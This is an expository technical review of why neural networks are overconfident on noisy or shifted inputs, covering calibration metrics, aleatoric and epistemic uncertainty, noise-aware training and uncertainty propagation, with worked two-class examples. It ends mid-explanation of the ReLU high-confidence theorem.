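# Overconfident neural networks on noisy inputs, and methods that add calibrated uncertainty

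## Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes using examples with known answers. Some networks are classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the possible diagnoses for an X-ray. Others perform regression, which means predicting a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. A classifier also outputs a probability for each class, and anyone who acts on its prediction has to decide how far to trust that probability. A network is overconfident when the probability it gives to its chosen answers is higher than the fraction of those answers that are correct.

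A network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that the network EfficientNet misclassified. It labelled one a typewriter keyboard with 83% probability and the other a stone wall with 88%. Such errors matter most where the probability determines whether a person reviews the case. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) points out that in medical imaging, low-confidence cases go to a physician, so a confident error is likely to go unreviewed.

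Researchers have proposed many ways to correct overconfidence in neural networks. Some methods rescale the outputs of a trained network or average the outputs of several networks. Others put probability distributions over the weights, change the output layer, or add randomness to how the network evolves over time. These methods are not all designed to measure the same thing, so comparing them requires some definitions.

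### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. With only two classes, a single logit $z$ and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ serve the same purpose. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is usually defined as that probability, as in *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023).

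If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87, although the order of the classes is the same and there is no new information about the input. Confidence therefore depends on the scale of the logits, while accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. An input that scores badly on every class can therefore get the same confidence as one that scores well on one of them, and the softmax has no output for "none of these".

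A regression network in its simplest form outputs one number, a point forecast, with no indication of how far off it may be. A common extension, which de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, has two outputs, or heads: one for a mean $\mu(x)$ and one for a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Together they define a bell curve over possible answers. Training then minimises, up to a constant,

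$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x)$$

where $y$ is the true value. A large variance softens the penalty for a miss, and the logarithm charges for that protection whether or not a miss occurs. The variance head thus learns the typical size of the error in each region of the training data. Where there are no training data, nothing in the formula holds the variance to any particular value.

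### What calibration asks for

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of being right. Writing $\hat y$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $c(x)$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(\hat y = y \mid c(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions that all have confidence 0.7. If seven of them are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single prediction with confidence 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong.

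Calibration is useful because it lets people base decisions on predicted probabilities. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If this person knows the true chance of rain, the best rule is to take the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. A calibrated forecast justifies the same rule for someone who knows only the forecast, even if it differs from the true chance.

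Calibration is distinct from both accuracy and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A network that is right nine times in ten but always has confidence 0.6 is accurate and badly underconfident. If a network gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, a cut-off between the two values would remove all the errors, but the network is miscalibrated because its answers at 0.98 are never right. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, changes a network's confidence without changing its accuracy.

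A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 10% of patients have a disease and a predictor gives every patient a probability of 0.10, it is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 10% of the patients who received 0.10 are ill. It is also 90% accurate, because it always predicts "healthy". But it finds no ill patients and cannot tell any two patients apart. Gopalan and Hu show more generally that always predicting the average label satisfies the definition of perfect calibration.

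They also warn that calibration is an average over a population and can fail badly for a small group within it. For example, suppose half of the images are clean and the network classifies 95% of them correctly, while the other half are noisy and it classifies 65% correctly. If its confidence is 0.80 on every image, it is calibrated over the whole set but overconfident by 15 points on the noisy images, where caution is needed.

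Calibration has stricter definitions when there are more than two classes, but most studies check only the top class. Lane notes that a safety-critical decision may depend on an unlikely but dangerous alternative, which requires the whole vector of probabilities to be calibrated.

### Expected calibration error and its rivals

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $b$ with $n_b$ predictions, the share that is right with the average confidence:

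$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.95, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.65, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The network is overconfident in both bins, but the ECE does not show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

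Averaging within bins can hide errors completely. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a two-class predictor with a bin where half the scores are 0.35 and half are 0.65, but the true rate is 0.5 for both groups. The average score is 0.5, so the measured gap is zero even though every score is off by 0.15. The binned estimate also depends heavily on the number of bins, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists several studies that found it biased.

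ECE also has a weakness in its definition, separate from binning. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A predictor that outputs 1/2 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the outputs shift to 0.499 and 0.501, each towards its true label, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, although the predictor has become slightly more informative. Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a measure of calibration error, including stability under tiny changes, and conclude that no measure yet has all four. Lane counts 82 metrics in the literature. Most studies still report ECE, which is good enough to reveal a large gap between confidence and accuracy, but a difference of a point or so between two methods may come as much from the bins as from the methods.

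Unlike ECE, the log-likelihood and the Brier score reward informative predictions as well as calibrated ones. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. It penalizes confident errors heavily. With the sign reversed to make it a loss, it is 0.01 when the true class had probability 0.99 and 4.6 when the true class had probability 0.01. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. It is bounded, so one absurd prediction cannot dominate it. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no prediction scores better on average than the true probabilities. The disease predictor above has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.09, while a predictor that is certain and always right has a Brier score of 0.

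For regression, the usual check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the true values, and they should also be narrow, since an interval wide enough to hold every value has perfect coverage. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold at each input. Intervals that contain 99% of the true values on easy inputs and 81% on an equal number of hard ones still have 90% marginal coverage.

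The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence doesn't change the AUROC, so a good AUROC is not evidence of calibration. Researchers also use the AUROC to test whether an uncertainty score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

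### Two coins

If thousands of tosses have shown that a coin is fair, the probability that it will land heads is 0.5. For an untossed coin from a bag of bent coins, the forecast is also 0.5, because there is no reason to favour either side. If each coin then lands heads nine times in ten tosses, the forecast for the fair coin barely changes. The forecast for the bent coin rises to (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83, assuming every possible bias was considered equally likely at first.

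The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric (from the Latin for dice) because the outcome is random given everything the forecaster can observe, and more tosses will not reduce it. The uncertainty about the new coin's bias is epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge). It comes from not knowing the right model, and evidence reduces it. The new coin involves both kinds, because the next toss is still random even after a million tosses have established its bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a purer example of epistemic uncertainty. An English speaker may think the Swahili word "kichwa" is equally likely to mean "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would resolve the uncertainty.

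A single softmax probability cannot distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede to Bayesian critics that this may not matter to someone who must decide at once. It does matter when the person can wait or find out more. De Jong and colleagues contrast a photograph of an unfamiliar but clearly visible object with one in which something blocks the view. A human expert can help with the unfamiliar object, but the blocked view requires a new photograph.

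Aleatoric uncertainty is "irreducible" only in the sense that collecting more examples with the same input features won't remove it. Two classes that overlap when the data record only one feature can separate cleanly once a second is available. Similarly, anyone who could measure the exact position and speed of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes, what is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another.

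### The dispute over separating them

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that the definitions of both kinds of uncertainty become ambiguous when someone has to compute them. Suppose training has ruled out every model of a coin except one in which it always lands heads and one in which it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the surviving models, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many models survive. Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however large the sample. This error counts as irreducible only if the model has to be a straight line, since fitting a curve would remove it.

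In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the confusion to the use of two terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for four things: a model's uncertainty, how much that uncertainty is expected to fall with more data, the model's actual performance, and the spread of the data. They propose starting from the decision to be made and the loss used to judge it. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part is the amount by which new data is expected to lower it. This definition gives the variance for squared-error loss and the entropy, a standard measure of a probability distribution's spread, for logarithmic loss.

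*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) concludes that some uncertainty can be reduced only by data from a different source. In its example, all the training data comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the model must predict a label in another region, where a hidden bit determines it. More training data from the first region provides no information about that bit. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is roughly how much the plausible models disagree about the answer, therefore stays at one bit however much of this data is added, and it classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic. By the standard definition, however, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data removes. A single example from the second region would remove all of it.

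The construction is extreme because none of the training data fall in the region in question. If a small share $\eta$ of them did, the uncertainty would shrink, but Young shows that this takes on the order of $1/\eta$ examples. A network trained only on clean images and then used on noisy ones is in a similar position. It may gain little from more clean images but a great deal from a modest number of noisy ones.

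Researchers also disagree about whether existing methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and, for the twelve that allow it, split the total uncertainty on ImageNet into two estimates. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. De Jong and colleagues, in a February 2026 version of their paper, reply that correlation alone doesn't prove that the methods fail, because accurate estimates should also correlate if ambiguous images tend to be rare.

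The reply is logically sound, but Mucsányi and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They put the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45, though they derived that figure with a different splitting formula. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a plain network's estimate and a score for how far an input lies from the training classes in the network's internal representation. That score was the best at detecting corrupted images at the corruption level they had trained it on for the benchmark, but no longer the best one level higher.

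De Jong and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. They first trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, then shuffled a growing share of the labels. A good aleatoric estimate should not depend on the size of the training set, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it usually rose as the set grew. No method kept the two estimates fully independent. The best result came from a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, on ImageNet, where only the epistemic estimate behaved as it should. Part of the difficulty may be inherent, because a network trained on few examples of some kind of input has little basis for estimating how noisy those inputs are. A system that uses the two estimates to decide how to handle each case needs to be tested this way first.

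### Four kinds of troublesome input

Discussions of overconfidence often run together four situations that call for different behaviour.

Input noise is a random disturbance that leaves the right answer as it was: grain from a camera sensor, motion blur, static on a recording. (Wrong labels in the training data are a separate problem, with methods of its own.) Noise destroys information, because many different clean inputs $x$ could have produced the same noisy reading $\tilde x$. An ideal predictor averages over them:

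$$p(y \mid \tilde x) = \int p(y \mid x)\, p(x \mid \tilde x)\, dx$$

With slight noise, all the clean inputs that could have produced the reading have the same label, so confidence should hardly fall. With total noise, the reading carries no information, so the prediction should return to the base rates of the classes, which are an even split only if the classes are equally common.

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs used in training and those met in use. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of plants, which look very different after rain than after a drought. The right answer is still among those the network can give, so a good predictor still finds it where it can, and its confidence falls by as much as its accuracy. Distribution shift overlaps with noise. If the training set contained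 noisy images, the network could learn how noise affects the answer, and the remaining uncertainty is largely aleatoric. A noisy image is also a shifted one if every training image was clean, and this adds epistemic uncertainty.

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a network can choose from. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a bird shown to a network trained to tell cats from dogs. Calibration offers no target for this input because neither label can be correct, yet the softmax probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must still sum to one. Even a 50:50 split would be misleading, since a blurred picture of a real cat or dog can produce the same probabilities. The system should decline to classify the bird, which requires a score separate from the class probabilities, or at least a threshold on them. AUROC is the natural metric for evaluating such a score.

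Adversarial inputs differ from all of these because an attacker chooses them, looking for a small change that flips the prediction but preserves the meaning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reprint a scathing film review that a model correctly classified as negative until one word was changed from "this" to "that". Random noise of the same size would almost never produce such a change, so good performance under random noise is weak evidence of safety under attack. A good predictor keeps its answer, because the correct answer has not changed. Low confidence would be second best, but it is hard to rely on, since an attacker who knows how the system computes its uncertainty can search for inputs that it misclassifies with high confidence.

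## Why noise makes a network trained on clean data too confident

When inputs become noisy, a good predictor's confidence falls along with its accuracy. The confidence of a network trained only on clean inputs often falls too little, and can even rise. A problem with a single input feature shows why, and is simple enough that we can calculate the correct probabilities exactly.

### Two overlapping classes

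Suppose two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are equally common. Within each class the feature $x$ follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred at +1 for the positive class and at −1 for the negative one. The log-odds of the positive class are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other class. Because the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule reduces them to a comparison of the two bell curves at $x$:

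$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

A network trained on many such examples can match this exactly with a single logit, $2x$. It predicts the positive class whenever $x$ is above zero. On clean inputs its accuracy and mean confidence are both 84%, so it is calibrated.

Now suppose a worse sensor adds independent noise with mean zero and variance 3. The variances add, so each class now has variance 4. The divisor in the formula rises from 2 to 8, and the correct log-odds become $x/2$. At $x = 2$, the correct confidence is therefore 73%, but the network still computes a logit of 4, which the sigmoid turns into 98%.

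For noise of any variance $v$, the correct log-odds are $2x/(1+v)$. The table gives results for several noise levels, with mean confidence calculated by numerical integration.

| Noise variance | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correct confidence at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 76% | 86% | 88% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 73% |
| 8 | 63% | 92% | 61% |

Noise lowers the network's accuracy by pushing some readings across the boundary at zero. It also spreads the readings out, so their average distance from the boundary grows from 1.17 to 1.79 when the noise variance is 3. The network becomes more confident because the size of its logit increases with distance, although much of the extra distance is noise rather than evidence for a class. As a result, the network is wrong with at least 95% confidence on 11% of noisy inputs, compared with 0.7% of clean ones.

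The network's decision boundary is still in the best place for these noisy readings, on which no classifier could exceed 69% accuracy. The network also still ranks the readings correctly from least to most certain, so only the scale of its confidence is wrong. The right correction depends on how noisy the input is. Dividing the logit by 4 would correct the confidence at this noise level, but it would leave clean inputs with a mean confidence of 64% at an accuracy of 84%.

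The argument assumes that training ties the network's confidence to the noise level of the training data, that the network does not detect a different noise level in a new input, and that confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, a distance that noise tends to increase. All three assumptions hold in the example, but each can fail in a real network.

### Whether training fixes the noise level

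In the example, the slope of the logit is 2 divided by the variance within each class, so the slope encodes how noisy the training data were. Training finds this slope because the log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule.

Experiments with wrong labels, rather than noisy inputs, give some evidence that real networks pick up noise from their training data in this way. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares a classifier trained on clean labels with versions trained on deliberately corrupted ones. With clean labels, mean confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With random errors in 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. Theory predicts this shift towards lower confidence. If a fifth of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped, an input whose true class is 98% certain has the matching label only 79% of the time, and a network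 that fits the labels well will output 79%.

The evidence is limited because each noise level had only one training run. Those runs also used corrupted labels for temperature scaling, which may have caused some of the lost confidence. The 6.6-point gap on clean labels shows that a network can be overconfident before any noise is added, which the two-class example leaves out. Noise at test time then adds to that gap.

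### Inputs that reveal how noisy they are

The noise level is hard to estimate from a single reading, but an image has thousands of pixels, and grain is easy to see in a plain background. Suppose each input in the example came with 100 background pixels that are exactly zero in clean data. Under noise of variance 3, the average of their squares would be close to 3, with a typical error of about 0.4. A predictor that used this average as an estimate of the noise variance could set the slope of the logit almost correctly for each input, which would nearly eliminate the overconfidence.

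Training only on clean data does not teach a network to use visible noise. Training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the training loss never changes its weights, so they keep their random starting values unless some other part of the training procedure shrinks them. At test time, noise in such pixels passes through these random weights and makes the logit vary more. Visible noise therefore helps only if the network has learned to use it, which requires the noise level to vary during training.

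### Noise that lowers confidence

The link between noise and distance from the boundary is the weakest part of the argument. A deep network classifies an image by features such as edges and textures, and noise can break up the patterns its units respond to. The outputs of those units then shrink, the logits move closer together, and confidence falls.

The two-class example can represent this with a disturbance that multiplies every reading by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1 before adding noise of variance $v$. The class centres move to $+a$ and $-a$, and the variance within each class becomes $a^2 + v$. For a disturbed reading $x'$,

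$$\text{correct log-odds} = \frac{2a}{a^2+v}\,x', \qquad \text{network's logit} = 2x'$$

If the disturbance halves every reading and adds no noise, the network is underconfident, with an accuracy of 84% and a mean confidence of about 74%. The network becomes overconfident once $v$ exceeds $a(1-a)$, which is at most 1/4. In this model, any noise with a variance above a quarter of the original variance therefore produces overconfidence, however much the signal shrinks.

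A drop in confidence therefore doesn't prove that a network handles noise well. With $a = 0.5$ and $v = 0.5$, accuracy drops from 84% to 72%, but mean confidence drops only from 84% to 78%, so the network is overconfident by 6 points.

Measurements on real data show that noise can make a network less or more confident. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) measures the entropy of predictions, which is higher when a network is less confident, on radio signals and recorded speech. Under speckle noise, which disturbs strong parts of a signal more than weak ones, a conventional network's entropy levelled off at a noise level of about 0.6, while entropy kept rising with the paper's proposed smoothing method. The paper also reports that some runs appeared more confident under noise than on clean data. Levelling off is a problem only if accuracy keeps falling,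 so the entropy curves alone don't show how large the overconfidence was. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, summarise earlier work on image classifiers cautiously, saying that overconfidence "can become more visible" on corrupted images.

Noise thus has two opposing effects on confidence, and which is stronger depends on the network, the features it uses and the kind of noise. The reason to expect overconfidence is that confidence tracks accuracy only if the two effects balance almost exactly, and nothing in training on clean data makes them balance. When noise moves an input far from the training data, the confidence of many common networks can also become arbitrarily high.

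### Training on noisy inputs

The most direct remedy is to add the noise to the training data. If every training input in the example has added noise of variance 3, the network learns the logit $x/2$ and is calibrated at that noise level. But it is underconfident on clean inputs by 20 points, the same as the network whose logit was divided by 4.

Training on a mixture of clean and noisy inputs works better when the noise level varies in use. Suppose half of the training inputs are clean, half have noise of variance 3, and nothing marks which are which. A reading of 2 is then about equally likely to be clean or noisy. The best confidence would be 98% if it were known to be clean and 73% if it were known to be noisy, so without that knowledge it is 86%. It rises only to 87% at a reading of 3 and 92% at 5, whereas the clean-trained network gives more than 99.9% at 5. A large reading is evidence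 for the positive class but also for noise, since a clean reading of 5 would lie four standard deviations from the nearest class centre. A network trained on varied noise can learn to take both into account.

Training on the mixture removes the overconfidence only on average over that mixture. At a reading of 2, 86% confidence is still about 13 points too high for noisy inputs and 12 points too low for clean ones.

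Noisy training can also improve accuracy. It cannot do so in the one-feature example, where the boundary never moves, but an image classifier can learn to rely on features that survive the noise. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after replacing each pixel, with probability $p$, by a random value. They corrupted the test images in the same way, at independently chosen levels. Accuracy at each test level was highest when the training level was about the same. Training at $p$ of about 0.65 gave the best accuracy averaged over all test levels, which supports using that value when the test level is unknown.

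Their networks still classified 80–90% of clean digits correctly after training on images with three quarters of the pixels replaced. The paper's theory explains this by showing that, under heavy noise, a very wide network reduces to a simple rule that compares the input with the average training image of each class. The part of the output that distinguishes the classes is proportional to $1-p$, the share of the signal that survives. This resembles the drop in slope from 2 to 1/2 in the example, because noisier training data produce smaller differences between the scores in both cases. But the theory assumes training with squared error, and the experiments measured only accuracy, not confidence. The noise level that gives the best average accuracy may well make the network underconfident on clean digits.

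*Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Zeng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty in a regression problem where the noise comes from the model's own errors. A simulation that needs little compute models two merging vortices by tracking ten numbers that summarise the flow. At every time step, a network corrects these numbers by drawing from a predicted distribution of errors, and the corrected state is the starting point for the next step. Every training step began from an accurate state, but in use small errors accumulate over 400 steps, so the network receives inputs with a kind of noise that its training data lacked.

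The resulting forecasts were severely overconfident. Across 200 simulated runs, the average forecast was accurate, but the 95% intervals were so narrow that they were almost invisible on a plot and often missed the true values. The team then added Gaussian noise to the network's training inputs at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Coverage rose with each increase. Noise of 5% still left the forecasts overconfident, 15% brought coverage closest to its stated level across most interval widths, and 20% made the intervals slightly too wide and the average forecast less accurate.

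The improvement in coverage therefore came with lower accuracy, and Zeng and colleagues recommend a noise level of 10–15% as a compromise. They expect the best level to differ between problems. Their evidence comes from a single flow, and the training data covered the first 38 of the 40 time units used to evaluate the forecasts, so it is a weak test of whether the same noise level would work on a new flow.

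### The noise level as an extra input

Many instruments report how precise each measurement is, so a network can be given the noise variance $v$ along with $x$. It could then in principle learn the logit $2x/(1+v)$ and be calibrated at every noise level.

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, tested whether networks use such information. They built networks with two inputs of equal size, one for the data and one for the standard deviation of the noise in each feature. Separate layers processed the two inputs before later layers combined them. One version was an ordinary network. The others used methods meant to provide better uncertainty estimates:

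- Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves random deactivation of units on at test time and reads uncertainty from the spread of repeated runs
- DropConnect, which does the same with individual weights
- Flipout, a way of training Bayesian layers, whose weights have probability distributions in place of single values
- an ensemble of five separately trained networks
- DUQ, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the nearest class centre

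They trained these networks on Two Moons, a toy dataset of points on two interlocking half-circles, and trained all except DUQ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. Test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was similar across networks, from 85.9% for Flipout to 88.7% for Monte Carlo dropout. Each network was trained at a single noise level, which was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. In testing, the stated noise level ranged from 0 to 0.3 for Fashion-MNIST and from 0 to 2 for Two Moons. If a network had learned what the second input means, its confidence should have fallen as the stated noise rose.

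Most of the networks barely responded to noise. Only the ensemble and Flipout clearly lowered their confidence on both datasets, the ensemble most of all. The ordinary network became badly miscalibrated on Two Moons. Training on a wider range of noise levels (five between 0 and 0.8) made the networks less responsive, and the confidence of most methods hardly varied with the stated noise. In a small regression test, the ensemble was again the most responsive, while Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect gave wide uncertainty that did not change with the input noise. The calibration errors showed no consistent pattern.

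The design may explain much of this. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich fed the original data point into the first input unchanged and filled the second with random numbers drawn at the chosen noise level. The data were therefore equally reliable whatever the second input contained. In the two-class example, this means supplying a clean $x$ with a stated $v$ unrelated to it, so the correct logit remains $2x$ for every $v$. The training loss rewards a network for ignoring the second input, and training with more noise levels would only reinforce that.

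The ensemble's response then needs another explanation. Its members were not trained on large values of the second input, so their predictions probably conflicted, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers confidence. Lower confidence is useful when an input is unfamiliar, but here it is weak evidence that the ensemble learned a relationship between noise and reliability. The experiment does show that adding the noise level as an input, even to a Bayesian network, does not by itself make confidence depend on that input.

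Douglas, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions*, studied a series of networks that reconstructs particle tracks in a neutrino detector filled with liquid argon. One network in the series receives measurements of track fragments, decides which fragments belong to the same shower of particles, and picks out the fragment that started each shower. For every measurement, the researchers drew a noise level between 10% and 30% of the true value and added noise of that size. They trained 50 networks that received the actual noise levels and 50 that received a constant instead.

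The networks with access to the noise levels linked fragments correctly in 86.4% of cases, against 84.6% for those without it. On the easier task of finding the first fragment, the difference was smaller, 92.8% against 92.3%. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, and the small difference was well within the variation between networks. The informed networks were also more confident on average, which their higher accuracy justified. When the researchers varied the noise level, the advantage in linking fragments began to appear at roughly 5–15%.

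Both groups had trained on noisy inputs, which probably explains their equal calibration. Knowing the noise level helped instead by making it possible to give reliable measurements more weight. Suppose that in the two-class example, $x_1$ is clean and a second, independent reading of the same class, $x_2$, has added noise of variance 3. The correct log-odds are then $2x_1 + x_2/2$. A network that uses these weights is right 87% of the time. One that weights the readings equally is right 81% of the time, which is worse than the 84% it could achieve by using $x_1$ alone.

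### Propagating the noise through the layers

A network can also account for a known noise level without retraining, by calculating how much uncertainty a given amount of input uncertainty causes in the output. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the noise in several features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere.

For a linear layer the calculation is exact. Let the layer compute $h = Wx + b$, where $W$ is its matrix of weights and $b$ a constant, and let $x = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The mean of $h$ is $W\mu + b$, so its deviation from the mean is $W\varepsilon$, and

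$$\operatorname{Cov}(h) = E\left[W\varepsilon\,\varepsilon^{\top}W^{\top}\right] = W\,\Sigma\,W^{\top}$$

In the two-class example, $W$ is 2 and $\Sigma$ is 3, so the logit's variance is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. For a reading of 2, the logit is 4 with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

The covariances matter even when the noise is independent across input features. Suppose two features have noise variances of 3 and 1, and a layer computes their sum and their difference. Each result has variance 4, and their covariance is 2. If the next layer adds the two results, the second feature cancels and the output is twice the first feature, with variance 12. A method that tracks only the variances gives 4 + 4 = 8. Such errors can build up from layer to layer until much of the uncertainty is lost.

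Most networks have nonlinear functions between their linear layers, and no exact rule of this kind exists for them. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When a bell curve passes through it, the negative part piles up at zero, so the result is no longer a bell curve. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) approximates this result by treating the ReLU as a straight line around the mean of its input. The mean and standard deviation then pass through unchanged if the mean is positive or zero, and both become zero if the mean is negative.

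They prove that this is the best Gaussian approximation for a single ReLU as measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. (They count as Gaussian the limiting case in which all the probability sits at one point.) For example, if the input has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5, 69% of the true output lies on the original bell curve and the other 31% sits at zero, so keeping the curve gets most of the probability right. If the mean is −0.5, 69% sits at zero, so a single point at zero is the better match.

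In the second case, the unit still gives a positive output 31% of the time, but the approximation gives the output no uncertainty. The older approach, called moment matching, would keep the output's true mean and standard deviation, which are about 0.20 and 0.41, but it shifts the means away from the values that the network normally computes. Petersen and colleagues report that this leads to poor predictions when moment matching is applied to networks that have already been trained. Their method leaves the ordinary predictions unchanged.

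Treating every layer as a straight line also makes the whole calculation compact. The slopes of all the layers multiply together, and the output covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top}$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. Computing it takes about as many evaluations of the network as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer, so it is cheap for a classifier with ten classes even if its images are large. Petersen and colleagues compared the result with a million random samples on small networks, with four ReLU layers, that classify iris flowers. Their method matched the sampled distribution slightly better than a more expensive form of moment matching did. The formula uses only the slopes at the reading itself, however, so it can go wrong when the noise is large enough to switch many units on or off.

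In the two-class example, even averaging the sigmoid exactly over a logit with mean 4 and variance 12 only lowers the confidence for a reading of 2 from 98% to 85%, while the correct confidence is 73%. The remaining error comes from treating the clean value as equally likely to lie on either side of the reading. Clean values cluster around +1 and −1, so a noisy reading of 2 most likely came from a clean value closer to zero, around 1.25 if the class is positive or −0.25 if it is negative. An ideal predictor averages over these plausible clean values, which requires knowing how clean inputs are distributed as well as how large the noise is.

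## Why confidence grows far from the training data

In the two-class example, the logit $2x$ keeps growing with $x$, even at readings far beyond any training example. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for classifiers built from ReLU units with an ordinary linear output layer. Their confidence approaches 1 as the input moves farther out in almost every direction.

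### The theorem

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, and so does the network as a whole. In the region of input space where one pattern of on and off units holds, the logits are therefore

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where $V$ has one row for each class. Functions of this form are affine. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so there are finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions are also convex: the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it.

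Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it away from the origin along a ray. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave it and come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

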